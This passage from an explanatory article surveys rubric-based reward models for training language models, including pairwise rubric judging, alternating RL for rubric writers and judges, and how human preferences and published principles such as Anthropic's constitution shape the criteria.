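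The largest version predicted preferences correctly 88.3% of the time on average across three tests, compared with 81.4% for the best conventional reward model. The gap was widest on pairs where the worse reply had the more attractive style (83.4% against 44.8%). On RewardBench, the conventional model did better, at 95.1% against 92.8%.

The approach also works for pictures. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extracts criteria from a few labelled pairs of images and merges them into one rubric. With this rubric, GPT-5's choices matched human choices 76.1% of the time, up from 72.4%. This was close to the 76.9% scored by a specialised reward model from the team that created the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.3%. A few comparisons can therefore be enough when the judge model already encodes much of what people like and the rubric only has to help apply it.

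In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. Both receive a reward of 1 when the judge's choice matches the recorded preference and 0 when it doesn't, and the judge also receives a bonus for addressing every criterion. Training alternates between the two models so that each stays fixed while the other learns.

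They used the result to train the same starting model as Viswanathan and colleagues. Averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, with and without adjustments for style and length, the model scored 51.7 when trained with these rubrics fitted to preferences, 47.9 with Skywork, and 44.1 with checklists derived only from instructions. On the creative-writing pairs from *Beyond Correctness*, which conventional reward models judged little better than chance, the new judge was right 63.2% of the time.

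A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested a judge on 300 difficult pairs. It chose correctly 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. Some of this gap comes from how "good" and "poor" were defined, because GPT-5 had graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred reply from the rejected one. Their remedy is still sensible. They train the rubric writer on example rubrics that moved a judge towards or away from the recorded choice, and train the judge to ignore a rubric that looks misleading.

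### Comparing replies under a rubric

Yes-or-no verdicts often produce ties, as they did for letters A and B once the criterion about help was gone. Jia and colleagues avoid this by having the judge compare two replies on each criterion. The judge lists the differences between the replies, then follows a general guide to write weighted criteria for that pair. It scores the pair on each criterion, from −2 if the first reply is much worse to 2 if it is much better.

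For A against B, the judge might give the quality of the memory a weight of 3 and a score of −2, and practical help a weight of 1 and a score of 2. The result is

(3 × (−2) + 1 × 2) / (3 + 1) = −1

so B wins. The yes-or-no rubric missed this because both letters mention a memory, while a direct comparison shows that B's is much better. During training, the judge compares each reply with a random one from its group, as in Wei and colleagues' system for creative writing, and programs add or subtract points for requirements such as length.

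*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate scores but makes them finer. It replaces each verdict with the probability the judge assigns to "true" minus the probability it assigns to "false". If the judge assigns a 95% probability that letter B contains a specific memory and a 70% probability that letter A does, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4 instead of both being 1. After a short period of imitation, the rubric writer and the judge learn from pairwise preferences alone.

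Ties may have a large effect on measured accuracy. In the same paper, a pair of commercial models that wrote and applied rubrics picked the preferred reply 71.3% of the time when they compared replies, but only 42.1% when they scored each reply separately. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower figure probably includes ties as errors.

### Where human preferences still enter

In some of these systems, people's choices shape the criteria. Jia and colleagues tested changes to their general guide on about 2,000 pairs that people had judged, and kept the changes that improved agreement. The judge matched human choices between Chinese replies 74.6% of the time with the original guide and 82.3% with the improved one. The 2,000 pairs are far fewer than the 26 million used to build the rival reward model.

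Other systems use human knowledge in the form of reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics from such answers, and in their medical experiment these rubrics gave a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without reference answers and 34.8% for rubrics written by people. With a good answer to work from, the model could write the criteria about as well as people did.

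The recorded preferences don't always come from people. Kawabata and Sugawara trained on UltraFeedback, in which a language model graded the replies. A rubric fitted to such data reproduces that model's preferences. It may also pass on some of what the model's human raters liked, as with reference texts written by commercial models.

Rubrics therefore often reduce the number of new comparisons developers need, but they don't make human preferences unnecessary. The reduction is greatest when a capable judge model can already apply the standard. If the standard is new to the model, as one company's tone of voice might be, people still have to supply examples or choices.

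### Written principles in deployed assistants

Mahmoud and colleagues note that rubric rewards have roots in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model compared pairs of replies using written principles about harm, and a reward model learned from those choices and from human choices about helpfulness. The principles were the same for every prompt, whereas most recent rubrics are specific to a single prompt.

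Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Each describes how the company wants its assistants to behave and is much broader than a rubric for a single reply. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to create training examples and rank possible responses. OpenAI has said that it trains its models to follow the principles in the Model Spec.

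Neither document gives the reward formula, the judges or weights used in training, or the share of the reward that comes from human comparisons. They show which standards the companies have chosen, but not how far written principles have replaced human raters.
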